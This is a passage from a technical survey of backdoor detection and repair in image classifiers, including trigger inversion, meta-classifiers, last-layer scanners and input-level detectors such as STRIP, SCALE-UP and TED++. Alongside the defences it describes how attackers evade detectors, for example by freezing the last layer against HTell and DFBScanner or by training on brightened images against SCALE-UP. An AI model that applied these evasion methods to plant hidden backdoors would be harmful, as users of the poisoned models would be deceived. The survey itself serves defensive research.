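Here $\delta_{\text{all}\to t}$ is the smallest change that sends images from all other classes to class $t$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger. The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on every image. The second rests on the assumption that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice.

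The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so the method treats every class in turn as the possible target. For a class $c$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $v$ that solve

$$\min_{m,v}\;\sum_{x}L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot v),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1,$$

where the sum runs over clean images. The expression inside $f$ is the formula for a stamped patch, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, which lets the search adjust it gradually. The first term falls as more images move to class $c$. The second adds up the mask values and so penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images. Without that condition, the search could shrink the mask until the pattern did nothing.

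The result is one mask size per class. If $s_c$ is the size for class $c$, the anomaly index is

$$A_c=\frac{|s_c-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances $|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)|$. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

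Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5, and the median distance from it (the MAD) is 7.5. The first class has an index of 61.5/(1.4826 × 7.5), or about 5.5, so the method reports it as the target class of a backdoor. The next smallest mask, 60, has an index of 1.2. With the other nine sizes unchanged, the cut-off is a mask size of about 51, so the method would miss a backdoor whose smallest working trigger had size 52.

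Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four themselves with the BadNets attack, using a white square in the bottom-right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to strongly excite chosen neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

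| Model | Attack | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 digits | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB, 43 traffic signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face, 1,283 people | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig, 65 people | BadNets | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square, 2,622 people | Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark, 2,622 people | Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574.2 |

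The recovered triggers all succeeded more than 97.5% of the time, but they did not exactly match the originals. For the last two models, they were much smaller and appeared in a different part of the image. The search finds the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, and a network can respond to patterns that its attacker never used.

The outlier rule is less reliable when a model has many classes, because its 95% confidence applies to each class separately. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the cut-off by chance. The YouTube Face model has 1,283 classes, so that would be about 29 false alarms. In the backdoored version, the method wrongly flagged 23 clean classes as well as the real target. If mask sizes were also independent, a clean ten-class model would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. The clean models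 in the experiment had fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests, but there were too few of them to estimate a false positive rate.

Searching every class is also slow. The YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full search of the larger Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the first few steps of the search usually show which classes have small masks. They therefore stopped early for most classes and finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious and another 100 chosen at random, which cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours. The shorter search still found the target class, with nine false alarms.

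### Large, moving and selective triggers

A large trigger weakens the argument behind Neural Cleanse because the first inequality gives only an upper limit. A picture blended into a CIFAR-10 image at $\alpha=0.2$ corresponds to a mask of 0.2 at each of the 1,024 pixels, for a total size of about 205, which is larger than every mask in the worked example. The network may respond to a smaller part of the picture, as the two Trojan Attack models did, but this is not guaranteed. WaNet's warp and ISSBA's sample-specific triggers are even harder to recover, because no single mask and pattern can reproduce them.

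A search at one fixed position can still find a moving trigger if the network responds to the patch wherever it appears, but not if the right position depends on the image. Xiang and colleagues give the example of glasses, which the attacker has to fit to each face, so no fixed mask can place them correctly across a whole set of photographs.

They also object to testing defences only on a patch in a fixed corner, as Wang and colleagues did with the BadNets models. This attack is a fairly easy test for a detector. A filter could find the poisoned training images just by checking the distribution of pixel values at each position, and in their experiments, moving the patch by one row or column at test time severely reduced the attack's success.

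The attacker can also make a trigger that works only on some classes, such as stop signs but not other signs. A pattern that moves all classes to the target may then need a large mask, even though the real trigger is small. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by searching each pair of source and target classes separately and measuring what fraction of the source images a pattern can move to the target class. With $K$ classes there are $K(K-1)$ pairs, which is 90 for CIFAR-10, 1,806 for GTSRB and 39,800 for Tiny ImageNet.

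An all-to-all attack, which gives each source class its own target, also defeats the outlier rule, because every class then has a shortcut leading to it and no mask necessarily stands out.

Clean models can cause errors too, if one of their classes has a small universal adversarial perturbation.

### Classifiers trained on other classifiers

A defender can train a second classifier to recognise backdoored models from examples, without defining what a backdoor looks like. Each training example is an entire network, labelled "clean" or "poisoned". Networks differ in depth and number of weights, so the defender first needs a way to describe them all in the same form.

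Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, a CVPR paper from 2020, used the networks' answers to a fixed set of artificial images. Two of them, Saha and Pirsiavash, also devised the hidden-trigger attack. They optimise the images $z_1,\dots,z_M$ together with a simple classifier $h$:

$$\min_{z,h}\;\sum_{n}L\big(h([f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)]),\,c_n\big)+\lambda\sum_{m}\lVert\nabla z_m\rVert_1.$$

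Here $f_n$ is the $n$-th network, $c_n$ is its label, and the square brackets join the outputs into one list. With ten patterns and ten classes, the list has 100 numbers. The last term keeps the patterns smooth. Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random parts of the networks during training to prepare the detector for unfamiliar architectures.

One detection experiment used about 2,000 trained networks for each of four datasets, half of them with a backdoor. Every backdoor used a small square patch and affected one source class. Ten patches appeared only in the networks used to train the detector, and ten others only in the networks used to test it.

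The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on GTSRB and 0.94 on Tiny ImageNet. The false positive rate depends on the defender's threshold, so the AUC alone does not determine it.

Testing a model is fast once the detector exists, because each pattern needs only one pass through the network. On MNIST, images of random noise were enough to replace the optimised litmus patterns when poisoned images made up a large share of the training data. With 1% poison, accuracy fell to almost 60% using noise, while the litmus patterns stayed above 95%.

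Kolouri and colleagues report a large lead over a method they call "Neural-Cleanse", but they tested a modified version of it. Their version is given the trigger's size, drops the penalty on the mask, and scores each model by the class pair on which the attack works best. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, an ECCV paper, described each network by its reaction to a single bright pixel. The defender starts from a black image $I_0$, changes the pixel at position $(i,j)$ to every possible value $v$, and records the highest probability that each class $k$ reaches:

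$$S_k(i,j)=\max_{v\in[0,1]}\,p_f\big(y=k\mid I_0\text{ with pixel }(i,j)=v\big).$$

Doing this for every position gives one map per class. A network with a patch backdoor tends to have higher peaks in its maps because it has learned to react strongly to local details. In the average signature of the ImageNet models, the highest value was 0.90 with a backdoor and 0.07 without one. On MNIST the two values were much closer, at 0.33 and 0.27.

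The method needs only the network's outputs, but it requires many passes through the network. One signature takes 200,704 passes for a $28\times28$ MNIST image with 256 brightness values, and would take about 12.8 million for a $224\times224$ image.

Huang and colleagues trained the detector on 300 clean and 300 backdoored models per dataset and tested it on the same number of new ones. For ImageNet, they used only ten classes and 100 models of each kind. The triggers were random patches in the training models and small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST in the test models, and their positions varied in both.

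| Dataset | One-pixel signature, accuracy | Neural Cleanse, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.72% | 60.53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.59% | 63.16% |
| GTSRB | 88.47% | 60.71% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 88.69% | 54.42% |

Half of the test models were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and Neural Cleanse did little better. It's hard to tell which of its assumptions failed, because the attacks varied the trigger's size, position and pattern at once. The accuracy figures also count missed backdoors and false alarms together.

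The signature detector's accuracy depends on how closely its training models resemble the suspect model. When Huang and colleagues trained it on two MNIST architectures and tested it on a third, accuracy dropped to between 76.50% and 85.20%. They reduced the number of models needed by treating each class's map as a separate training example. With 100 pairs of clean and backdoored models, this raised accuracy on GTSRB to 97%.

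Both detectors therefore take little computation to apply but a lot to prepare. Their tests also covered only patch triggers, which particularly favours the one-pixel signature. WaNet's warping leaves a black image unchanged, so probing single pixels does not directly reveal a warping backdoor.

### Little data, no data or no access to the weights

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (ECCV 2020) reduces the need for clean images. In its data-limited version, the defender has about one image per class and computes two kinds of perturbation for each possible target class. One is a universal pattern that moves images from all the other classes to the target, and the other is specific to a single image. Image-specific perturbations can reach the same class in many different ways in a clean model, but in a backdoored model both kinds tend to exploit the backdoor and so produce similar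 features. Unusually high similarity for one class therefore suggests a backdoor.

The data-free version starts from random noise instead of photographs. It adjusts the noise to excite neurons in a late layer and checks whether one class's score rises far more than the others'. If the backdoor depends on a few very responsive neurons, the adjusted noise should activate it.

These searches use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Computing them requires access to the weights. A company that offers its classifier only as an online service does not give customers that access. B3D, presented at ICCV in 2021, performs trigger inversion in this black-box setting by estimating gradients from queries. A common way to do so is to try small random changes $\varepsilon_j$ in both directions and compare the results:

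$$\nabla F(u)\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[F(u+\sigma\varepsilon_j)-F(u-\sigma\varepsilon_j)\big]\varepsilon_j.$$

In trigger inversion, $u$ describes the candidate trigger and $F$ is the loss. The slope of $F$ can be estimated from loss values alone, without the model's weights. For example, if $F(u)=u^2$ and $u=3$, steps of 0.1 in either direction give $(9.61-8.41)/0.2=6$, which is exactly the slope. But a trigger has hundreds or thousands of adjustable values, so an estimate from a few random directions is noisy. With 50 directions, each update takes 100 evaluations of the loss, and each evaluation may involve a whole set of images. The search is already slow with the weights, and working without them makes it slower.

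### Recovering triggers with an image generator

*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, ICCV 2025) addresses the confusion between triggers and adversarial perturbations. They argue that searching over individual pixels easily produces noise that fools clean and backdoored models alike. Their method restricts the search with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic image remains.

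DISTIL takes a generator that already exists and lets the suspect classifier steer it. At each step $t$, the generator would normally draw the next image from a distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The method shifts the mean to

$$\tilde\mu_t=\mu_t+\Sigma_t\nabla_{x_t}\log\frac{f(y_{\text{tar}}\mid x_t)}{f(y_{\text{src}}\mid x_t)}+\lambda\eta_t.$$

The middle term moves the image away from a source class and towards a possible target class. The last term adds random noise $\eta_t$, which should disrupt fragile adversarial patterns but leave robust triggers intact. If the classifier assigns the finished image to the target class with high enough probability (95%, for example), the image becomes the candidate trigger $\delta$.

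The next step is to add the candidate to real images of the source class and calculate

$$\text{score}=\mathbb E_{x}\big[p_{\text{tar}}(x+\delta)-p_{\text{src}}(x+\delta)\big].$$

If the average probability is 0.90 for the target class and 0.05 for the source class, the score is 0.85. If the target class averages only 0.10 and the source class still averages 0.70, the score is −0.60. The model's overall score is the highest score over all pairs of classes. A faster version tries only the most dissimilar source class for each target, which cuts the number of searches on Tiny ImageNet from 39,800 to 200.

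The paper calls DISTIL "data-free", but this applies only to recovering the trigger. The score needs held-out images from the source class.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared DISTIL with 11 other detectors on models from BackdoorBench, using 11 attacks on each of three datasets. DISTIL's accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 94.9%, and it was highest in 25 of the 33 combinations. Here are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with BTI-DBF, a detector that separates normal features from backdoor features, as the strongest rival on WaNet:

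| Attack | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 76.4% | 84.0% | 94.9% |
| Blended | 65.2% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| ISSBA | 66.1% | 72.6% | 90.3% |
| LIRA | 54.9% | 80.0% | 90.6% |
| WaNet | 63.7% | 86.8% | 84.4% |

Neural Cleanse performed best on BadNets, the attack closest to its assumptions. DISTIL performed much better than Neural Cleanse when the trigger was not a patch.

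Results were more mixed on models from TrojAI, a US government programme that releases clean and backdoored models in rounds. DISTIL scored between 78.4% and 84.6% in the six rounds tested. K-Arm, a trigger inversion method that concentrates its search on the most promising classes, did better in three of them, scoring 91.3% against DISTIL's 83.1% in the first. But K-Arm fell to 61.7% in round 11, where DISTIL scored 80.4%. A version of DISTIL adapted to networks that locate objects scored 63.7%, which was the best result in that comparison but low for deciding whether to trust a model.

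These are accuracies, so they don't show how many clean models a user would wrongly reject.

### Scanners that examine only the last layers

Two preprints from 2026, by largely the same team, avoid searching for triggers altogether. A classifier's last layer takes the features $h$ of an image and computes a score for each class, $z_i=w_i^{\top}h+b_i$. Whatever the trigger looks like, it must eventually give the target class the highest score. With the usual training loss, the gradient for the target's weights on a triggered image is

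$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=-(1-p_t)\,h.$$

Each training step therefore moves $w_t$ towards the features of the triggered images. These updates can leave traces in the weights, or make the model too likely to assign unfamiliar inputs to the target class.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the second effect. Its scanner, HTell, skips the layers that process an image and feeds random lists of numbers into the final part of the network. For most architectures, it then averages the resulting probabilities for each class and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. In one test with ten-class models, the threshold was 0.179, while an even split would give each class 0.1.

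In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) present DFBScanner, which examines the parameters of a model's last layer without running the model. It starts from up to 62 indicators, such as the average weight of a class, the length of its weight vector and its bias $b_i$. It combines a selection of them into one score per class and compares the profile of scores with the average profile of clean models. If the profile differs too much, the scanner flags the model as backdoored, and the class with the highest score is the likely target.

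An earlier method, DQ, checked only the average weight, which depends heavily on the architecture. In a test with eight patches on GTSRB, DQ found all 40 backdoored GoogLeNet models but none of the 40 backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 models. DFBScanner found all 40 of the GoogLeNet models and 37 of the PreAct-ResNet18 models.

| | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored / clean models in the main test | 4,850 / 426 | 4,320 / 382 |
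| Backdoored models detected | 99.03% | 97.22% |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 2.11% | 4.19% |
| Average time per model | 12.69 ms | 1.05 ms |
| Known clean / backdoored models used for calibration | 85 / 485 | 160 / 864 |

The abstract of the DFBScanner paper gives a false positive rate of 0.95%, based on two false positives in a smaller test of 210 clean models. The full test produced 16 false positives among 382 clean models. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected all the backdoored ResNet-18 models but only 66% of the backdoored models that used a small six-layer convolutional network.

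Both teams ran older detectors on smaller sets of models. The following figures come from the DFBScanner paper, which used 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. For each class, MM-BD searches for the input that gives that class its largest lead over the others.

| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged | Average time per model |
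|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58.3% | 13.81% | Over 24 hours on Tiny ImageNet |
| ECCV 2020 detector, data-free version | 22.42% | 10.48% | 2.8 hours |
| MM-BD | 38.67% | 21.43% | 7.6 minutes |
| DQ | 64.08% | 11.43% | 0.23 ms |
| DFBScanner | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1.06 ms |

The paper gives 45.33% for Neural Cleanse, but its results for the four datasets add up to 700 of 1,200 models, or 58.3%. The figures for the ECCV 2020 detector on Tiny ImageNet also raise doubts. It found 26.79% of the backdoored models in this paper and 0.7% in the HTell paper, although both papers used 280 backdoored and 44 clean models and report the same false positive rate.

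The inventors also restricted the slower methods, Neural Cleanse and the ECCV 2020 detector, to the presumed target class on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Neural Cleanse normally compares the masks of all classes, so this did not test the full method. The large difference in speed is much better established than the exact differences in accuracy, because the new scanners do not run a separate optimisation for every class.

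A second limitation is that the scanners, although they need no images, must be calibrated on models that the defender already knows to be clean or backdoored. For a new architecture, somebody has to train these models. When its calibration models covered only half of the attacks, DFBScanner still had detection rates between 88.17% and 100% on the four datasets. Yu, Fang and colleagues also tested it without calibration, by comparing all the models in a collection and flagging the outliers. In the hardest of these tests it missed three of 54 backdoored models, but this approach requires most of the collection to be clean.

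HTell's main rule flags a model when one class responds too strongly, so it does not suit all-to-all attacks or some clean-label ones. For these, Yu, Yin and colleagues use a variant that compares a model's whole response profile with that of clean models. It found 99% of 700 all-to-all backdoors. In the clean-label test, it found 97.73% of the backdoored models but also flagged three of 30 clean ones. In practice, a user would not know the attack type in advance and would have to run both versions, which can only increase false alarms.

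Attackers who know about HTell and DFBScanner can evade both. They train a clean model, freeze its last layer, and then plant the backdoor by retraining only the earlier layers, so the last layer contains no trace of the poisoned images. In tests of this attack, HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, and DFBScanner's fell to 11.7% and 2.5%. The evasion lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in the HTell experiments and by more than two in the DFBScanner experiments.

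Probing one block earlier raised HTell's detection rate to 92.1% and 89.3%. An attacker who expected this could try freezing that block too, but the backdoor would then have to fit into fewer trainable layers.

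## Detection experiments on incoming images

A company that rents access to somebody else's classifier may never see the training data or weights, but it can still check each image before acting on the classifier's output. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to submit an image that contains the trigger, so the detector can look for it there. This is difficult because the detector has to judge images quickly and one at a time.

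Many of these detectors turn a strength of the attack against it. A BadNets patch works equally well on a cat, a ship or a truck, so the network must give the trigger priority over everything else in the picture. If a defender changes the rest of the picture, the prediction should therefore stay the same. For an ordinary image it should change, because it depends on the content. (Pre-trained encoders output features instead of a class, so they need different detectors.)

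### STRIP: mixing in other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each of $N$ copies of the incoming image with a different clean image and pass the blends to the classifier. If $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$, the image's score is

$$H(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}.$$

The inner sum is the entropy of one prediction, which measures its uncertainty. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, while a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.08. STRIP flags images with an unusually low average entropy.

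Gao and colleagues describe their score as measuring how much the predicted class varies between blends, but the formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each blend. A clean image whose blends all received confident predictions for different classes would also score low.

The defender can set the threshold without having seen a trigger. The method treats the scores of known clean images as a normal distribution and picks the point below which the accepted share of clean images falls. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a 1% false positive rate put the threshold at 0.28. Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 blends per image:

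| Dataset and trigger | Triggers missed at a 2% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | – |
| MNIST, heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, one trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract claims that STRIP misses less than 1% of triggers at a 1% false positive rate, but the MNIST square is an exception.

Large triggers, which Neural Cleanse handles poorly, do not necessarily defeat STRIP. When a Hello Kitty picture was blended over whole CIFAR-10 images, every triggered image scored lower than every clean one, but the margin was small. The highest triggered score was 0.0024 and the lowest clean score was 0.0035.

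STRIP requires class probabilities and a supply of clean images to blend with each incoming image. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6.

### Rare triggers and false alarms

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even more heavily in a working classifier than in a poisoned training set, because triggered images may be much rarer. Suppose the classifier receives 1,000,000 images, 100 of them with a trigger, and the detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. It raises 95 correct alarms and $0.05\times999{,}900=49{,}995$ false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is correct. If $\pi$ is the share of triggered images, $d$ the detection rate and $q$ the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

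$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)q}.$$

If STRIP caught all 100 triggered images, it would raise only five more correct alarms, and at a 1% false positive rate it would still raise 9,999 false ones. At the original detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half the alarms to be correct.

Laboratory tests usually use too few images to show that a detector's false positive rate is very low. If a detector raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean images, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.15% (at 95% confidence), or about 1,500 false alarms in a million clean images. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms.

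Many papers report only the AUC, which is calculated here over images instead of models and does not specify the false positive rate. Some detectors have a mathematical guarantee on that rate.

### Triggers that do not survive blending

STRIP fails if blending the input with another image destroys the trigger. WaNet's warp and ISSBA's hidden text are fine pixel patterns that depend on the image, and blending disturbs them. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP had an AUC of 0.989 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, but 0.475 for WaNet and 0.498 for ISSBA, no better than chance.

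Their own detector makes the image brighter instead. It multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps them at the maximum, and counts how often the classifier $C$ keeps its original answer:

$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac15\sum_{n\in\{3,5,7,9,11\}}\mathbf 1\big[C(nx)=C(x)\big].$$

If four of the five brightened copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. A high score is suspicious because a trigger often still works after brightening, while an ordinary object becomes unrecognisable. Guo and colleagues also give a proof, but they treat the network as a much simpler model and assume that the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. The proof therefore provides little evidence about ordinary poisoning rates.

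SCALE-UP uses only the classifier's predicted labels and needs no clean images. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.971 for BadNets, 0.918 for WaNet and 0.945 for ISSBA. The lowest of the six results was 0.816, for a clean-label attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. A second version uses 100 clean images per class to correct for classes whose predictions are unusually stable under brightening, but this raised the average AUC only from 0.928 to 0.933. Detection adds about 5% to the prediction time when the classifier processes an image's brightened copies together.

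Multiplying pixel values by 11 pushes any value above 23 on the 0–255 scale to the maximum, so most of a normal photograph turns white. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TED++* that capping values at 255 can also alter the trigger. When they ran SCALE-UP, its AUC for WaNet was 0.725 on CIFAR-10 and 0.301 on GTSRB. The GTSRB result is far below 0.5, which means that clean signs usually looked more suspicious than triggered ones. SCALE-UP competes with their own method, but the gap between 0.918 and 0.725 on CIFAR-10 shows how much these results depend on the set-up.

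An attacker who controls training can also evade SCALE-UP by teaching the network to classify brightened triggered images correctly. When Guo and colleagues tried this with BadNets, SCALE-UP's AUC dropped to 0.467. However, a little random noise greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, so a defender could add noise as a second measure, at least against this version of the attack.

Liu, Li and colleagues presented TeCo in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (CVPR 2023). TeCo drops the assumption that a trigger survives every change. They noticed that triggers withstand some kinds of damage very well and others badly, while clean images withstand most kinds about equally. The detector applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, one at a time and at five increasing strengths. For each corruption $k$, it records the first strength $L_k$ that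 changes the label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 values.

For example, if an image changes label at strength 3 under seven corruptions and at strength 4 under the other eight, it scores 0.5. If it changes at strength 1 under seven and never under the other eight, it scores 2.5 and looks suspicious.

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against seven attacks on five datasets and report an AUC about 10% higher than that of existing detectors. TeCo needs only the classifier's predicted labels and no clean images, but it may query the classifier up to 76 times for one picture. Without clean images, the defender also can't measure what false positive rate a given threshold produces.

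### Triggers that work on only some classes

A selective trigger breaks the shared idea more directly, because the prediction then depends on both the trigger and the object. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to classify images from seven classes as "horse" when the trigger was present. The trigger worked on 98.20% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. STRIP blends other pictures into the input, which can weaken the evidence for the source class that the trigger needs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against such a trigger unless the defender already has some triggered images.

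A defender with access to the network's inner layers can examine how it reaches a prediction instead of testing how stable the prediction is. A cat image containing a trigger may be close to other cat images in feature space in the early layers and move towards the target class only in later ones. TED, a method from 2024, ranks a set of clean images at each layer by their distance from the incoming image and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class.

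This works badly with few clean images. The nearest image from the predicted class can be far away and still come first in the ranking. TED++ therefore adds a distance limit $\tau_\ell$ at each layer, estimated from the distances between clean images:

$$R_\ell(x)=\begin{cases}|V| & \text{if the nearest clean image of the predicted class is farther than }\tau_\ell,\\[2pt]\text{its rank among all clean images} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

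Here $|V|$ is the number of clean images, so an image beyond the limit gets the worst possible rank. With five clean images for each of ten classes, this rank is 50. The detector learns which sequences of ranks are normal for clean images and flags an input whose sequence does not fit.

Le and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and gave TED++ five clean images per class. The last two attacks in this selection use selective triggers, and SSDT also varies its trigger from image to image.

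| Attack | STRIP, AUC | SCALE-UP, AUC | TED++, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.641 | 0.964 | 0.994 |
| Blended | 0.739 | 0.688 | 0.921 |
| WaNet | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.917 |
| TaCT | 0.460 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| SSDT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.998 |

TED++ also had an AUC of 0.996 against Qi and colleagues' adaptive patch attack and 0.931 against their adaptive blended attack. Le and colleagues take this as evidence that poisoned and clean images still separate in most layers. But Qi and colleagues designed those attacks to evade older detectors, so these results don't show how TED++ would fare against an attacker who knows how it works.

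TED++ achieved an average AUC of 0.967 on CIFAR-10 and 0.958 on GTSRB across nine attacks. With only two clean images per class, the minimum it normally requires, the averages were 0.946 and 0.878. On Tiny ImageNet, the average across four attacks was 0.892. Providing five images per class for that dataset requires 1,000 verified images.

The paper reports no false positive rates, but its F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, give some indication of them. For TaCT, the AUC was 1.000 but F1 was 0.952, so the chosen threshold caused errors. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, TED++ either wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones or missed about 9% of the triggered ones. A false positive rate of 10% would mean almost 100,000 false alarms in the million-image example.

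### Removing the trigger before classification

Flagging a suspicious image does not give the user a correct classification, so input filtering tries to remove the trigger and let the classifier recognise the real object. Variational Input Filtering, presented at ECCV in 2022, passes each image through a network that compresses it with some loss, which is intended to remove the trigger but keep the object. Because clean images also lose detail, a variant classifies both the original and the filtered image and treats a difference between the two results as a sign of a trigger.

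Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, use resizing as the filter. They chose it because, of the ten image changes they tried against five attacks, shrinking an image and enlarging it again reduced the attack success rate most. Lite-BD shrinks each image by a random factor, which mixes neighbouring pixels, and restores its size with a network trained to sharpen ordinary photographs. If the predicted label changes, Lite-BD keeps the new label, on the assumption that resizing removed a trigger. Otherwise, it removes one band of frequencies at a time and checks the label each time. If the label never changes, it lets the original image through.

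The second stage is necessary for smooth triggers, which resizing hardly affects. With the first stage alone, attacks using Barni and colleagues' sinusoidal wave still succeeded 95.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 3.2% with the second stage alone but 22.6% with both, so the stages can interfere with each other.

Lite-BD needs only labels and no clean images. The following averages cover ten attacks per dataset:

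| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate after | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 7.2% | 82.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.7% | 73.4% | 11.3% | 64.2% |
| GTSRB | 93.3% | 82.6% | 20.0% | 68.0% |

Miah and Bi give no false positive rates, but the loss of accuracy on clean images sets a lower limit on them. That accuracy can fall only if labels change, so Lite-BD must have changed the label of at least 5% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 20% on Fashion-MNIST and 10% on GTSRB. At the CIFAR-10 rates, Lite-BD would make about 51,000 extra errors on clean images in the million-image example and classify about 82 of the 100 triggered images correctly.

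Lite-BD's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while ZIP and SampDetox, which repair images with diffusion models, took 1.70 and 6.17 seconds. Both of these slower methods left the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 almost fully effective, possibly because their diffusion models reconstructed the $6\times6$ trigger patch.

Changing the whole image damages clean content along with the trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, try to limit the damage by changing only suspicious regions. Their method, TRIM, divides the image into regions, ignores any that cover more than a quarter of it, and paints over the others one at a time using the surrounding content. It flags a region if painting over it changes the predicted label:

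$$d_i=\mathbf 1\big[f(\tilde x_i)\ne f(x)\big],$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the image without region $i$. TRIM then removes all the flagged regions together and classifies the result. STRIP looks for an answer that survives changes to the rest of the picture, whereas TRIM looks for a small part of the picture on which the answer depends.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, the average attack success rate fell from 97.94% to 3.77% and clean accuracy from 91.89% to 85.83%. For BadNets, detection accuracy stayed above 82% at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%. Further tests used less conventional triggers and included false positive rates:

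| Trigger | Attack success rate before / after | Clean accuracy before / after | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate patches, CIFAR-10 | 91.56% / 3.45% | 89.73% / 84.13% | 5.16% |
| Spread over several places, CIFAR-10 | 88.21% / 2.03% | 86.45% / 84.56% | 2.92% |
| Adapted to each image, CIFAR-10 | 98.12% / 16.34% | 90.56% / 86.03% | 5.06% |
| VSSC, a semantic trigger, ten ImageNet classes | 91.61% / 5.13% | 84.17% / 78.73% | 6.19% |

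At 2.92%, the lowest of these rates, TRIM would still raise about 29,000 false alarms in a million images.

The evidence that TRIM works on large triggers is limited, although the paper's title implies that it handles more than small patches. The main comparison used triggers of $3\times3$ pixels, apparently even for the "Blended" attack, and the test of larger triggers used $7\times7$. In that test, the attack success rate averaged 1.07% after treatment. A picture blended over the whole image, like Chen and colleagues' original trigger, has no small region that TRIM could remove. TRIM can also fail when an image contains two triggers and either is enough to produce the target class, because painting over one leaves the prediction unchanged.

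TRIM needs no clean images or access to the model's weights, but it can be slow. Filling one region of a high-resolution image took 5.87 seconds with a diffusion model and 0.02 seconds with a method that copies colours from neighbouring pixels. TRIM stores the regions it has examined, so after 1,000 images it had to fill only about 10% of the candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on the ImageNet classes.

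## Experiments on safe training and on repairing a model

A defender who finds most of the poisoned training images can delete them and retrain, but the rest may still be enough to plant a backdoor. A defender can instead train in a way that resists the remaining poison, or repair the finished model. Repair usually requires some clean images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* gives the typical amount as about 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

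### Unlearning what the network learns too quickly

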